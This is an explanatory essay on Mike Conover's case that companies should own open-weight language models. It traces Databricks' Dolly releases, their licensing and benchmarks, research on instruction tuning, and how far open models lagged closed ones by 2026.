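# Mike Conover's case for open, company-owned language models over closed APIs

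## Who is Mike Conover, and what did Dolly show?

Mike Conover is a machine-learning engineer who led work on Dolly, a language model that the data-software company Databricks released in two versions in March and April 2023. Businesses that wanted something like ChatGPT at the time mostly had to send their text to OpenAI or a similar company and pay for the answers. Conover argued in posts, talks and interviews that year that organizations should own and control their models instead. He could point to Dolly as evidence. It was small and cheap to make, and any business could use its second version for free, though it was mediocre by its makers' own account.

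Conover studied human networks before he worked on language models. He earned a doctorate in complexity science from Indiana University. In a June 2024 Latent Space podcast interview, *How AI is eating Finance*, he recalled that DARPA, the US military's research agency, had funded his doctoral research, which used Twitter data to study propaganda and misinformation campaigns. At LinkedIn he worked on the homepage news feed. He also had a paper in *Nature Communications* that treated 500 million job changes as a network of labor flows. By his account, this work could predict the next quarter's changes in the market value of S&P 500 companies. He then joined SkipFlag, a startup that the business-software company Workday bought, and became a director of machine learning at Workday.

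Conover established and led the engineering work on open-source language models at Databricks, according to *Mike Conover*, a biographical note from Silicon Flatirons. He left to found Brightwave with Brandon Kotara, a former Workday colleague. The company makes an AI research assistant for investment professionals and announced $6 million in seed funding in June 2024.

### What a business could own in early 2023

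A language model continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. It computes how likely each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The computation depends on the model's weights, or parameters, which are numbers learned in training. Models of Dolly's size have billions of weights, and anyone who has a copy of them can run and alter the model.

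OpenAI kept ChatGPT's weights on its own servers, and users could only send text in and get text back, an arrangement known as a closed API. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download, whether or not its makers also publish the training data and code. Conover wanted businesses to have company-owned models, meaning that an organization holds the weights, may lawfully use and alter them, and can run them on machines it controls. Being able to download a model didn't guarantee the legal right to use and alter it, and this caused most of the trouble in 2023.

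The first and most expensive stage of training a language model is pre-training, which uses very large amounts of text to produce a base model. A base model may have learned a great deal, but it responds to a request by continuing the text, as if the request were the start of a document. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of examples to change its behavior. When the examples pair requests with good answers, this is called instruction tuning, and it trains the model to do what the user asks.

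OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In February 2023 Meta gave academic researchers the weights of LLaMA, a family of base models, each of which had taken more than 80,000 hours on graphics processors (GPUs) to train. In March a Stanford team instruction-tuned a LLaMA model on about 50,000 examples to make Alpaca, which responded much as ChatGPT did. None of this helped a company that wanted a model for its products. OpenAI had not released ChatGPT's weights, LLaMA's were for research, and Alpaca came with LLaMA's restrictions plus others that arose from how Stanford had made the examples.

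### Dolly 1.0: thirty minutes on one machine

In *Hello Dolly*, Conover, Hayes and colleagues (2023) used Stanford's Alpaca examples to train a much older base model than Alpaca's.

That model was GPT-J, which the open research group EleutherAI had released in June 2021 under a license that allows commercial use. It has 6 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for OpenAI's GPT-3. EleutherAI had pre-trained it on the Pile, a collection of about 400 billion tokens of varied text. Stanford had produced the roughly 52,000 Alpaca examples using Self-Instruct, a technique in which a language model writes most of the requests and answers.

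The Dolly software puts each request into a fixed template with a sentence saying that an instruction follows, then the instruction, then a heading for the response. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights so that a suitable answer becomes the most likely text to follow that heading. A special marker shows where the answer ends.

Databricks reported in the code repository that training took 30 minutes on a single machine with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs. That is four GPU-hours, or about one twenty-thousandth of what a LLaMA model had used. On slower hardware, one pass through the data takes about three and a half hours with eight older V100s, or about seven with four A10s. Databricks later put the cost at under $30. This covered only the last stage of training, since EleutherAI had already paid for the pre-training and Stanford for the examples.

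The launch post compared answers from the original GPT-J with answers from Dolly. Asked to write a love letter to Edgar Allan Poe, GPT-J produced what looks like the transcript of a panel discussion, in which one speaker remarks, "You should never try to write a love letter to a dead person." Dolly began "Dearest Edgar Allan Poe", recalled a first meeting in a dimly lit stairwell, and signed off with a space for the sender's name. The letter is odd, because its writer wished at first sight never to see Poe again, but Dolly did write the letter it was asked for, after only half an hour of training on top of GPT-J.

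From examples like this one, Conover and colleagues inferred that much of the improvement in models like ChatGPT might come from focused instruction data rather than larger or better base models. Their evidence is too limited to establish this. They compared Dolly with its own base model on a few prompts they chose, and the post included no side-by-side test against ChatGPT. In the repository, Databricks also said it expected Alpaca to write better than Dolly, because Alpaca's base model had trained on a trillion tokens and benefited from years of scientific progress. Alpaca and Dolly had learned from the same examples, so any gap between them would have to come mainly from the base model. The Poe letter does show that a two-year-old model, free to download, could learn to follow instructions in very little time.

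### Why nobody could sell it

Anyone could download the first Dolly, but companies could not build products on it because of the Alpaca data. Stanford had published that data under a license that forbids commercial use. It had also generated the data with an OpenAI model, and OpenAI's terms of service barred customers from using its output to train competing models. Databricks therefore marked Dolly 1.0 as a research model.

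On the day of the launch, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) wrote that it was a shame the team had reused Alpaca's encumbered samples, and that he expected someone to make a freely licensed replacement soon. Databricks did so within three weeks. Ali Ghodsi, its chief executive, said in SiliconANGLE's *Databricks releases Dolly 2.0, an open-source AI like ChatGPT for commercial use* (2023) that people who wanted to try Dolly first asked whether they could use it commercially. Other well-known instruction-tuned models of that spring, including Koala, GPT4All and Vicuna, had the same problem.

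### Dolly 2.0: a contest among the staff

The replacement had to come from people. *Free Dolly* (2023), the launch post that Conover signed with nine colleagues, describes how Databricks collected it. OpenAI had used about 13,000 demonstrations of good answers and about 40 paid labelers to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Databricks had more than 5,000 employees, and many were curious about language models. Because they were also busy, the company ran a contest with a nightly leaderboard and a prize for the top 20 contributors, and collected more than 15,000 examples in a week.

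The contest covered seven kinds of task. Four were open questions ("Why do people like comedy movies?"), brainstorming, classification and creative writing. The other three gave the writer a passage, often from Wikipedia, to summarize, extract facts from or use to answer a question. These three resemble retrieval, a common business use of language models in which a system finds relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question, without changing the model's weights.

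Databricks told contributors not to use generative AI or any web source except Wikipedia, so that the data would be free of anyone else's terms, according to the dataset notes quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Open Source Language Model Named Dolly 2.0 Trained Similarly To ChatGPT*. Halfway through the data collection, staff were also allowed to rephrase and answer questions that colleagues had written.

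The launch post credits the dataset, databricks-dolly-15k, to more than 5,000 employees. That figure is probably too high, because it would mean about three examples each from the entire workforce, which is hard to reconcile with a contest that rewarded the most prolific contributors. Bitlauncher's *Latent Space Podcast 4/28/23 [Summary]*, an outside digest of an interview with Conover from that April, also mentions that some participants tended to dominate. The dataset's own notes use the safer word "thousands".

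Databricks fine-tuned a newer EleutherAI model, the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, on these examples and also made two smaller versions. It then published the training code, dataset and weights under licenses that permit commercial use. A company could now download the 24-gigabyte model, retrain it on private documents and sell what it built, which met every part of the definition of ownership. Willison ran the model, slowly, on a small rented machine.

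Businesses already had commercially usable base models, such as GPT-J, so Dolly 2.0 was less novel than the publicity suggested. Ghodsi acknowledged in VentureBeat's *Databricks releases Dolly 2.0, the first open, instruction-following LLM for commercial use* that other models were available for commercial use, but said, "They won't talk to you like Dolly 2.0." Databricks also had a commercial interest, since it rents out a platform for training models. Ghodsi told SiliconANGLE that he hoped people would train theirs on it, though they didn't have to.

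### How good was it?

Dolly 2.0 was not very capable, and its builders said so. Databricks' *dolly-v2-12b Model Card*, published with the weights, states that the model is not state of the art and that its weak points include complicated sentences, programming, arithmetic, facts, dates, lists of a set length and humor. The card adds that Dolly 2.0 lacks some abilities "present in the original model", such as writing a well-formatted letter. If "original" means Dolly 1.0, the second version had lost the skill shown in the Poe example.

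The samples chosen for the launch of version 2 support the warnings. In one, Dolly received a question about the default settings of a Databricks product, along with the relevant page of documentation. According to that page, customers who create a "warehouse" through the programming interface must specify the serverless type if they want it. Dolly incorrectly answered that they must specify the "pro" type. *Free Dolly* presents this as an example of summarization. Dolly could also take in very little text at once. Latent Space put the original limit at 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words.

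The model card lists each model's scores on seven standard tests of reading, reasoning and everyday knowledge, along with their geometric mean. Readers can use these scores to compare every Dolly model with its base model.

| Dolly version | Base model | Base model's mean score | Dolly's mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 6 billion parameters | GPT-J | 0.566 | 0.583 |
| 2.0, 12 billion | Pythia | 0.560 | 0.568 |
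| 2.0, 6.9 billion | Pythia | 0.544 | 0.573 |
| 2.0, 2.8 billion | Pythia | 0.523 | 0.545 |

The flagship version 2 model scored below version 1 despite having twice the parameters. It also scored below the 6.9-billion-parameter model of version 2. The gap to version 1 comes almost entirely from BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about a passage. The 12-billion model scored 0.568 on it, not far above random guessing, while version 1 scored 0.688 and the untuned Pythia 0.673. Without BoolQ, the 12-billion model and version 1 tie. Databricks suspected the composition and size of the fine-tuning data but said the question needed more study. Its launch post, by contrast, had stressed the quality of the employees' examples. The base model may also have contributed, since Pythia scored slightly below GPT-J before fine-tuning.

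These benchmarks don't measure how well Dolly follows instructions, which is what it was built to do. The tests are multiple choice and scored by which option the model gives the highest probability, so a base model can do well without being able to follow a request. The highest score in the card's table, 0.602, belongs to a 20-billion-parameter base model with no instruction tuning. Bitlauncher's digest of the April 2023 interview suggests that Conover made a similar point, that GPT-J and Dolly might score alike on benchmarks while producing vastly different answers. The point is right, but it leaves the case for Dolly's usefulness resting on samples that its makers picked.

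Databricks also did little to prevent offensive output. OpenAI's products had safeguards, which included training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Dolly came with a warning that it might produce objectionable content, because the Pile contains a lot of it. In Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023), Ghodsi argued that this risk mattered less for business customers with narrow uses than for a chatbot open to everyone. He conceded that the staff who wrote the examples were mostly male technology workers, with "very few doctors, very few musicians". Andy Thurai, an analyst at Constellation Research, told Tech Brew that Dolly was a good first step for companies that already knew how to manage and retrain models, but "a very dangerous experiment" for beginners.

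A later biography from Silicon Flatirons calls Dolly the first demonstration that open-source technology could achieve ChatGPT-like capabilities. "ChatGPT-like" must refer to the way Dolly responded, since its answers were far worse than ChatGPT's. Alpaca had responded the same way weeks earlier, but its weights and data were off limits to businesses. Conover has been more modest than the biography. When the host of the 2024 Latent Space interview recalled Dolly as the best open-source model of its time, Conover corrected him: "Dolly was never the best open source model". He added that it had demonstrated something many people at the time had not found obvious.

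## Why did Conover think companies should own their models?

Conover's main argument for ownership takes up four sentences, under the heading "Why Open Models?" in the post that launched the first Dolly. He was the first of nine signatories, who also included Databricks' chief executive, so it is a joint statement. Set out in steps, Conover and colleagues argued:

1. For many companies, the problems and data that could benefit most from AI are also their most sensitive intellectual property.
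2. Using a closed API means handing that material to another company, which may be unacceptable.
3. Organizations differ in how they weigh a model's quality, its cost and the behavior they want from it.
4. Most users of machine learning are therefore best served, in the long term, by owning their models directly.

The conclusion is much stronger than the premises. Steps 1 and 2 are about "many" companies and a transfer of data that "may be unpalatable", while step 4 is about most users. The argument works only if no easier arrangement offers enough privacy and flexibility, and if owning a model is worth the effort of running it and any loss of quality. The second condition looked doubtful in March 2023 because the model on offer, Dolly, was weak. But the conclusion is about the "long term", so Dolly's weakness doesn't refute it.

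Databricks soon cited its customers in support. According to KMWorld's *Databricks releases Dolly 2.0, a powerful and open large language model*, the company had heard repeatedly that customers would be "best served by owning their models", because they could build better models for their own fields without giving sensitive data to third parties. The wording is so close to the March post that it is probably Databricks' paraphrase of what customers said. A few months later, the Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the definition of open source, wrote in *Three takeaways from Data + AI Summit* that Databricks' clients were asking for open models even more than for proprietary ones, which the nonprofit found very surprising. Neither account gives figures. Databricks' customers also tend to have a lot of data and engineers to manage it, so they are better placed than most businesses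 to run a model.

### One firm, three arrangements

Suppose a software company has 200,000 old support tickets, full of customers' names, account details and descriptions of security faults. It wants a model to draft replies to new tickets. It could use a closed API, pay for a provider's model in a private cloud (computing capacity reserved for one customer), or run an open-weight model on its own machines.

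| | Closed API | Provider's model in a private cloud | Open-weight model on the firm's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the tickets? | The firm and the provider, within the limits of their contract | The firm and possibly the cloud company; the model's provider too, if the contract allows it | The firm |
| Who can change the model? | The provider; the firm can change its instructions and may be able to buy fine-tuning | The provider; the firm may be able to fine-tune with the tools on offer | The firm, within the license |
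| Who can withdraw it? | The provider, or a government acting on the provider | The provider, the cloud company or a government | Nobody can easily take back the copy, though a court or government could forbid its use |
| Who bears the running cost? | The provider runs the machines and charges by use | The firm pays by use or for reserved capacity | The firm pays for machines, power and staff, even when the model is idle |

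Whether a firm saves money by running its own model depends largely on how many replies it needs. If a suitable machine costs $2 an hour to run and a closed API costs one cent per reply, the machine costs $1,440 over a 30-day month. It is cheaper than the API only above 144,000 replies a month, and the threshold is higher if the firm also pays someone to maintain the machine. These prices are invented, but the same calculation applies to real ones.

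Many firms would rent the machines for an open-weight model. A cloud company could then have access to the tickets, as in the private-cloud column, although the firm would still choose and alter the weights. Dolly's launch post, for example, offered readers a program for building the model "on Databricks", which is itself a third party. Most of Databricks' customers already kept data there, so they could have built Dolly without letting a second company see it.

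According to Bitlauncher's digest of Conover's April 2023 podcast interview, the speakers thought older, simpler machine-learning methods were still good at sorting support tickets into categories, and that language models were best kept for work such as writing replies in a company's own tone. A firm could therefore own its sorting system outright and decide separately about the model that writes replies.

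### Does privacy require ownership?

The tickets fit the first premise well because they record real customers' problems, which makes them both useful and sensitive. Others in the industry agreed. Ghodsi told SiliconANGLE that companies wanted to keep their datasets away from third-party vendors. Vipul Ved Prakash co-founded Together, which hosts open models for paying customers. In Unusual Ventures' *How open source AI will find product-market fit* (2023), he listed control and privacy as a big reason to choose open models, since some data is not appropriate to send to a shared API.

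The second premise is weaker, because a firm can share data with a provider on stricter or looser terms. On March 1, 2023, about three weeks before the first Dolly appeared, OpenAI announced that it would stop training on data sent through its API unless the customer agreed, and that it would normally keep the data for 30 days. Under such terms, the provider still holds the data for a while, and the customer has to trust it to keep its promise. A hospital or defense contractor may be unable to accept that, but many other businesses already store their email and payroll with outside companies under similar promises.

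Conover's next company, Brightwave, depends on this kind of trust. Its customers are investment firms, and he told Latent Space in 2024 that their most interesting material is often not public, but that they were willing to share some of it with Brightwave. He attributed their confidence to his co-founder's experience running a federally regulated derivatives exchange, and to the controls Brightwave had from the start on who could see the data and how its systems handled it. This is a founder describing his own customers, but it suggests that even secretive firms will give sensitive data to a third party if they trust it and want the product.

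Owning the model doesn't guarantee privacy either. A model fine-tuned on the tickets may repeat one customer's details to another, because its weights contain no reliable record of who may read what. Agents, systems in which a model reads files, runs software and takes other actions, can also leak data. In Latent Space's *Why the Frontier Ecosystem must be Open* (2026), Databricks co-founders Matei Zaharia and Reynold Xin discussed how an agent could read confidential documents, install a compromised software package and leak what it had read. This could happen even if the firm owned the model and ran the agent on its own machines.

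### Fine-tuning for behavior, retrieval for facts

In the 2023 launch post, Conover and colleagues hoped that models would become something "every company can own and customize", but they didn't distinguish between kinds of customization. Xin told Unusual Ventures that Databricks made Dolly to show how easily a company could train a model for its own field. A reader could have concluded that the way to teach a model about a business was to train it on the business's documents.

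In 2024, Conover distinguished more sharply between facts, for which Brightwave relied on retrieval, and behavior, for which it used fine-tuning. He told Latent Space that he had no strong opinion about how much new information large-scale fine-tuning can put into a model. Once the Brightwave team was convinced a behavior was useful and repeatable, it had people write examples and trained a model on them. Conover compared fine-tuning a language model to turning a stem cell into a specialized cell, such as a kidney or eye cell.

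The support company would need both retrieval and fine-tuning. Suppose it shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14. With retrieval, it can replace one page in its help center, and the next draft will draw on the new page. A model fine-tuned on the old policy might keep putting 30 days in its drafts until someone retrained it. Fine-tuning would work better for habits that rarely change, such as the company's tone, the layout of a reply and when to pass a complaint to a manager.

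Retrieval also works with a closed API, where the firm only has to add the relevant page to the text it sends, and this weakens the case for ownership. Customization is a reason to own the weights mainly when the firm wants to change the model's behavior in ways that written instructions or a provider's fine-tuning service can't.

Such cases exist. Prakash said that Together's customers gained 10 or 12 percentage points of accuracy from fine-tuning, often on small models of 3 or 7 billion parameters. But he was selling the service and didn't name the tasks. Zaharia gave Latent Space a more specific example in 2026. Databricks had trained a model to turn pages of PDFs and other documents into structured data, and he said it was better than the leading general models and "probably like 100X cheaper". Companies do this narrow task in enormous volume, so it suits a specialized model. Building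 this one took an experienced language-model researcher, though, and Zaharia said it was still unclear when ordinary users could do the same.

Xin's expectations seem to have changed. In 2023 he predicted that most of the world would turn to fine-tuned models for serious applications, nearly all of them built on open models with at most tens of billions of parameters. By 2026 he thought general-purpose agents were already fairly capable, and that companies could rewrite much traditional software by getting their data into the right place and then "just slap some agent on top". That approach requires a company to control its data, but it works equally well with a rented model. Zaharia, in the same conversation, expected customization to become much easier, which would make the 2023 argument apply to more firms again.

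### Who can take the model away?

Conover and colleagues didn't mention the risk of losing access to a model. Databricks raised a milder version that November. Its slides for the US Department of Energy, *DoE Day, LLMs and AI on Lakehouse* (2023), list a vendor changing its price among the risks of proprietary models.

A much stronger example came in 2026. On June 12, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The models returned on July 1. A business that had built a product around one of them had to find a substitute for those 19 days. If it had been running downloaded weights, its model would have kept working.

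The episode supports the claim that ownership gives a company more control, but it doesn't show that most companies should own their models. A firm that ran an open-weight model instead of either of Anthropic's best models would have accepted lower quality all year to avoid an interruption of less than three weeks. It could also have prepared by following Xin's 2023 advice to build a layer between its software and the model, so that it could switch between models from several providers, whether closed or open.

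Swapping models can also cause problems. According to Bitlauncher's digest, the April 2023 interview covered how behavior can change between versions of the same model, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so that instructions written for one may work differently on the next. A company that owns its model can keep it unchanged for as long as it likes, which is useful if the company has tested the model's replies carefully or has to justify them to a regulator. But Zaharia said in 2026 that teams at Databricks and its customers felt the need to change models every few months. For them, being able to switch easily may matter more than being able to keep a model permanently.

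### What a clear license adds

Ownership also depends on a clear license, which the first Dolly lacked. According to *Free Dolly*, Databricks had to answer "probably not!" when asked whether the model could be used commercially. Ghodsi told VentureBeat that models trained on ChatGPT's answers were in a legal gray area. Dolly 2.0 removed that doubt, and Bitlauncher credits its clear licensing with much of its appeal to businesses. A clear license can still have conditions. For instance, anyone who publishes an adapted version of the Dolly 2.0 dataset has to release it under the same license.

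The restriction on OpenAI's output also affects firms that plan to move from renting a model to owning one. Xin suggested that a company might start with OpenAI, collect enough questions and answers to know what a good answer looks like, then try open models and fine-tune some of them. If it trained those models on OpenAI's answers, it could run into the same terms that kept Dolly 1.0 from commercial use. A model that only drafts support replies may not count as a competitor to OpenAI, but a cautious lawyer would check. The support company's 200,000 old tickets are a safer source of training examples, as long as its own staff wrote the replies and its customers' contracts allow this use.

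### Owning weights and publishing them

A company can own a model without anyone else having a copy. The firm in the support example doesn't have to publish its fine-tuned weights, and the tickets are a good reason not to. Some large companies have commissioned private models trained from scratch. Databricks bought the startup MosaicML to sell this service, and Ghodsi said in a16z's *AI Food Fights in the Enterprise* that it had worked for very large customers, though it was expensive and "not for the faint of heart". His interviewer, the investor Ben Horowitz, saw the appeal of data that nobody else could access, but wondered whether a bigger general model would give better answers with the same data.

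An interviewer asked Conover in 2024 why other companies hadn't published datasets written by their employees, as Databricks had. He replied that most companies that go to the trouble of creating such a dataset see a competitive advantage in being the only one to have it. He said Databricks was unusual because it benefits when more people have such resources.

The arguments from privacy, customization and control therefore support private ownership, but they don't establish that models should be released publicly. The obvious argument for public release is that few companies can afford to pre-train a good model, so most can own one only if somebody else supplies the weights, as EleutherAI did for Dolly. In 2024 Conover expected fewer companies to pay for their own pre-training and saw some harm in that. If he was right, other companies would depend more on the few that still published weights.

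This reply is strong, but it supports a narrower claim than open models for everyone. Businesses need only a few good base models that they may lawfully use, so not every developer has to publish every model. A developer could also license weights to selected businesses without releasing them publicly, much as Meta at first gave LLaMA's weights only to researchers. The firms would then own their models in the sense that matters here, while the developer decided who received a copy. Small firms might lose out, because a developer has little reason to negotiate with each of them, whereas anyone can download a published model.

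### What Databricks and Brightwave did in practice

Databricks rents out a training platform, so it earns more when companies build their own models than when they send requests to OpenAI. This is a reason to give less weight to reports of customer demand that don't include numbers, but it isn't evidence against Conover's argument.

Databricks did not follow the advice strictly either. Xin told Unusual Ventures in 2023 that supporting open source was "not exclusive" and that it was fine for Databricks to use something proprietary. In 2025 Databricks signed agreements to offer Anthropic's and OpenAI's closed models to its own customers. It had also released DBRX, a larger open general model, but then stopped focusing on such models because so many other developers were releasing them. Zaharia, who had signed the 2023 post, told Latent Space in 2026 that the company now builds systems from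 either external models or customized components. Its engineers write code with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

Brightwave, Conover's company, took a similar approach on a smaller scale. It chose not to build a foundation model for finance when rival startups were announcing theirs. Conover told Latent Space that a team can check whether several models' answers agree, and that Brightwave trains its own models to judge whether the sources support a claim. For some narrow jobs, such as retrieval or classification, it builds small models from scratch that are not language models.

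## Did cheap open models spread capability as he expected?

In March 2023, Conover and colleagues predicted that models like Dolly would turn language models from something very few companies could afford into a "commodity every company can own and customize". They also guessed that much of ChatGPT's quality might come from instruction data, and less from a larger or better base model. If that guess was right, the prediction was easy to believe, because a company would need only an old free model and some good examples to build its own.

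By late 2026, companies could download models far better than anything OpenAI sold when Dolly came out. But the base model turned out to matter a lot, only a few developers could afford to make good base models, and most businesses that used open models didn't customize them.

### What does it mean to democratize a model?

The launch post promised to democratize "the magic of ChatGPT". That same month, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Democratising AI* that AI companies used the word for four separate goals: letting more people use AI, help build it, share its profits, and have a say in governing it.

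Dolly helped most with development, since anyone could build on its weights, code and examples. Reynold Xin of Databricks told Unusual Ventures in 2023 that the employee-written dataset was far more valuable than the model, because he expected thousands of later models to include it in their training data. But Seger and colleagues warn that a release is not enough, because people also need computing power, training and easy tools before they can contribute.

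ChatGPT probably did more than Dolly to spread the use of language models, because anyone with a browser could try it, while Dolly needed an engineer and a powerful GPU. Elizabeth Seger told the podcaster Daniel Filan later in 2023 that making a model easier to customize also counts as democratizing use. Dolly allowed customization that ChatGPT didn't.

Dolly's effect on profits was indirect. Seger and colleagues were thinking of taxes, or pledges by AI companies to give away part of a very large windfall. Databricks proposed nothing like that. But Seger suggested to Filan that the leading labs would find it harder to keep a monopoly if more people could develop AI products.

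Dolly did not make AI governance more democratic, because Databricks alone decided what to release. Democratic governance could even hinder democratic development, since the public might vote to restrict some models. Seger complained that companies used "democratization", a word with good associations, to mean little more than access, and she described this use as "democracy-washed".

### What did the $30 pay for?

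Training Dolly took four GPU-hours and cost under $30, or less than $7.50 per GPU-hour. At $7.50 per GPU-hour, the 80,000 GPU-hours used to train a LLaMA model would cost $600,000.

About three weeks after Dolly 2.0, MosaicML released MPT-7B, a base model it had trained from scratch on a trillion tokens in nine and a half days for $200,000 (Willison, 2023). Willison thought MosaicML was releasing it mainly to advertise its training service. Dolly's base model, GPT-J, was slightly smaller and was trained on about 400 billion tokens. Pre-training computation grows roughly with parameters times tokens, so GPT-J would have needed about a third as much as MPT-7B, or perhaps $70,000 worth at MosaicML's 2023 prices. Databricks avoided that cost by using EleutherAI's model.

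Writing the examples also cost money, and the GPUs were by far the smallest expense. If each of the 15,000 examples in Dolly 2.0 took an employee five minutes to write, the full set took 1,250 hours of paid staff time.

So the $30 covered only the last step. That price still mattered to companies in 2023, because a published base model has to be paid for only once and any number of companies can reuse it. But they all then depend on somebody paying for the next base model. Databricks itself soon paid a reported $1.3 billion for MosaicML, according to MIT's *Helping nonexperts build advanced generative AI models* (2024).

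### Was it the data or the base model?

Two teams tested this within months of Dolly's release. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers, most of which came from conversations that users had posted online. In a blind comparison on 255 prompts, about 70 crowdworkers rated the best imitation at least as good as ChatGPT about 70% of the time.

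The researchers were impressed until they tested the models on facts. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into Google, ChatGPT scored 31. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 17 before imitation training and 10 after it, and the 13-billion-parameter model dropped from 20 to 15. The models had learned ChatGPT's style: with more training data, the share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, and the models learned to write lists where ChatGPT would. But using a larger base model steadily improved the test scores.

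Dolly 1.0 had learned from the same kind of data, since an OpenAI model had written Stanford's examples. One of its launch samples shows the problem. Asked for five science fiction books, Dolly produced a numbered list of five, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* appeared twice and *The Lord of the Rings* is fantasy. The untuned GPT-J had instead produced rambling text about procrastination. Half an hour of training had taught Dolly the form of an answer but hadn't made it much better at choosing books.

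Gudibande and colleagues got a more encouraging result for Conover when they trained the same base models on about 6,000 questions and answers written to resemble Natural Questions. The scores rose to 22 and 27. A small model could get close to ChatGPT on one narrow task. This fits Xin's account of why Databricks made Dolly, which he said people had misread as a challenge to OpenAI.

In *LIMA* (2023), the other team, Zhou, Liu and colleagues, fine-tuned a very good base model, the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, on just 1,000 examples. They selected 750 from sources such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and wrote most of the rest themselves. Crowdworkers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other models on 300 prompts. They rated its answer as good or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against an older OpenAI model. These figures may overstate LIMA's quality,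 because Gudibande and colleagues had shown how easily a confident style can win over such raters.

Zhou and colleagues also trained the same base model on Stanford's 52,000 Alpaca examples, the ones Databricks used for Dolly 1.0. Raters preferred LIMA. This is good evidence for part of Conover's guess, because only the instruction data differed. It also suggests that Databricks, whose staff contest had rewarded volume, could have used far fewer than 15,000 examples if it had edited them carefully.

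But LIMA's base model was about eleven times the size of Dolly's. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pre-training, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it which format to answer in. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) notes that later work has supported this idea from several angles, but that critics have exploited its vague terms, such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". Both 2023 teams trained only on fixed examples, so their results don't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts.

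The studies suggest that Conover and colleagues correctly identified where instruction-following comes from but were wrong about the source of most of the quality. A company could cheaply teach a model to respond like ChatGPT, but it needed a better base model, costing a lot more than $30, to get answers as good as ChatGPT's across many subjects.

### What Conover thought a year later

Conover expected fewer companies to pay for pre-training, for economic reasons. In June 2024, he told Latent Space that a "commodity-ish" run might cost $5 million to $40 million. Even the low end was 25 times what MosaicML had reported for MPT-7B a year earlier. A company that paid would also get less for its money over time. In the previous two or three months, he had noticed models starting to behave alike, probably because their developers trained them on much of the same text. He wondered whether something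 like Meta's Llama would become a standard base for everyone.

He thought the easier gains lay in new training data that gives a model specific behaviors. By then it was cheap to fine-tune a model repeatedly on different mixtures of examples and see what changed, and he considered this a very valuable skill.

This view is more defensible than the 2023 post. It combines the same enthusiasm for instruction data with an acknowledgment that somebody has to spend millions on the base model first. It also changes what "commodity" can mean. If base models are alike, buyers can treat them as interchangeable, even though hardly any could afford to produce one.

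Databricks had just made such a model, DBRX, which it released in March 2024. Press reports at the time put the training cost at about $10 million, well within Conover's range. Jonathan Frankle, a MosaicML co-founder who had joined Databricks with the acquisition, told MIT that DBRX wouldn't beat GPT at everything, but that customers could tune it to be excellent at the one problem they wanted to solve. Databricks later retreated from general models, which is roughly what you would expect from Conover's reasoning.

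### How far behind are open models?

The usual way to measure the gap between open-weight and closed models is to take an open-weight model's score and look up when a closed model first reached it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this on December 3, 2026. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Labs may have had private models at those levels sooner.

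Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, keeps a general index of model capability as well as narrower ones. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, separates tests with public questions from those with secret ones.

| Measure | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| General index, best open model (Raschka) | December 2026 | 3 months |
| General index, best US open model (Raschka) | December 2026 | 6 months |
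| General index, average since January (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Nine public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 2026 | 4–6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 2026 | 8–10 months |

Public benchmarks may make open models look closer to closed ones than they are, because developers can train on the questions, deliberately or by accident. Conover said in 2024 that this kind of overfitting was "100% happening" and advised companies to build their own private tests. A business choosing a model is probably safer assuming a lag of six to ten months than one of three.

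For many jobs the gap may not matter. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote in August that Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, another Chinese model, could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic rich. They were scathing about the excitement over DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, saying that nobody had used the model for economically valuable work.

The best open models are Chinese largely because the leading American labs don't publish their best models. These labs make money by selling access, so giving away the weights would undercut them. OpenAI and Google have released open-weight models, but not their flagships. Meta started the 2023 wave of open models with LLaMA, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, as available only through an API. The Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai, which makes GLM, have published the weights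 of leading models, though Alibaba kept its Qwen3-Max closed. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warned that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to cheaper Chinese open-weight models.

### What can a company run itself?

Dolly 2.0 took up 24 gigabytes, or two bytes per weight. Users now often compress weights to about half a byte each. At that size, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.8 that Willison ran on a laptop in November 2026 needs about 14 gigabytes. One developer, commenting on *How far behind are open models?*, said they used a similar Qwen model for routine coding despite having access to a much stronger closed one. The Qwen model needed close supervision, which helped the developer keep understanding the code.

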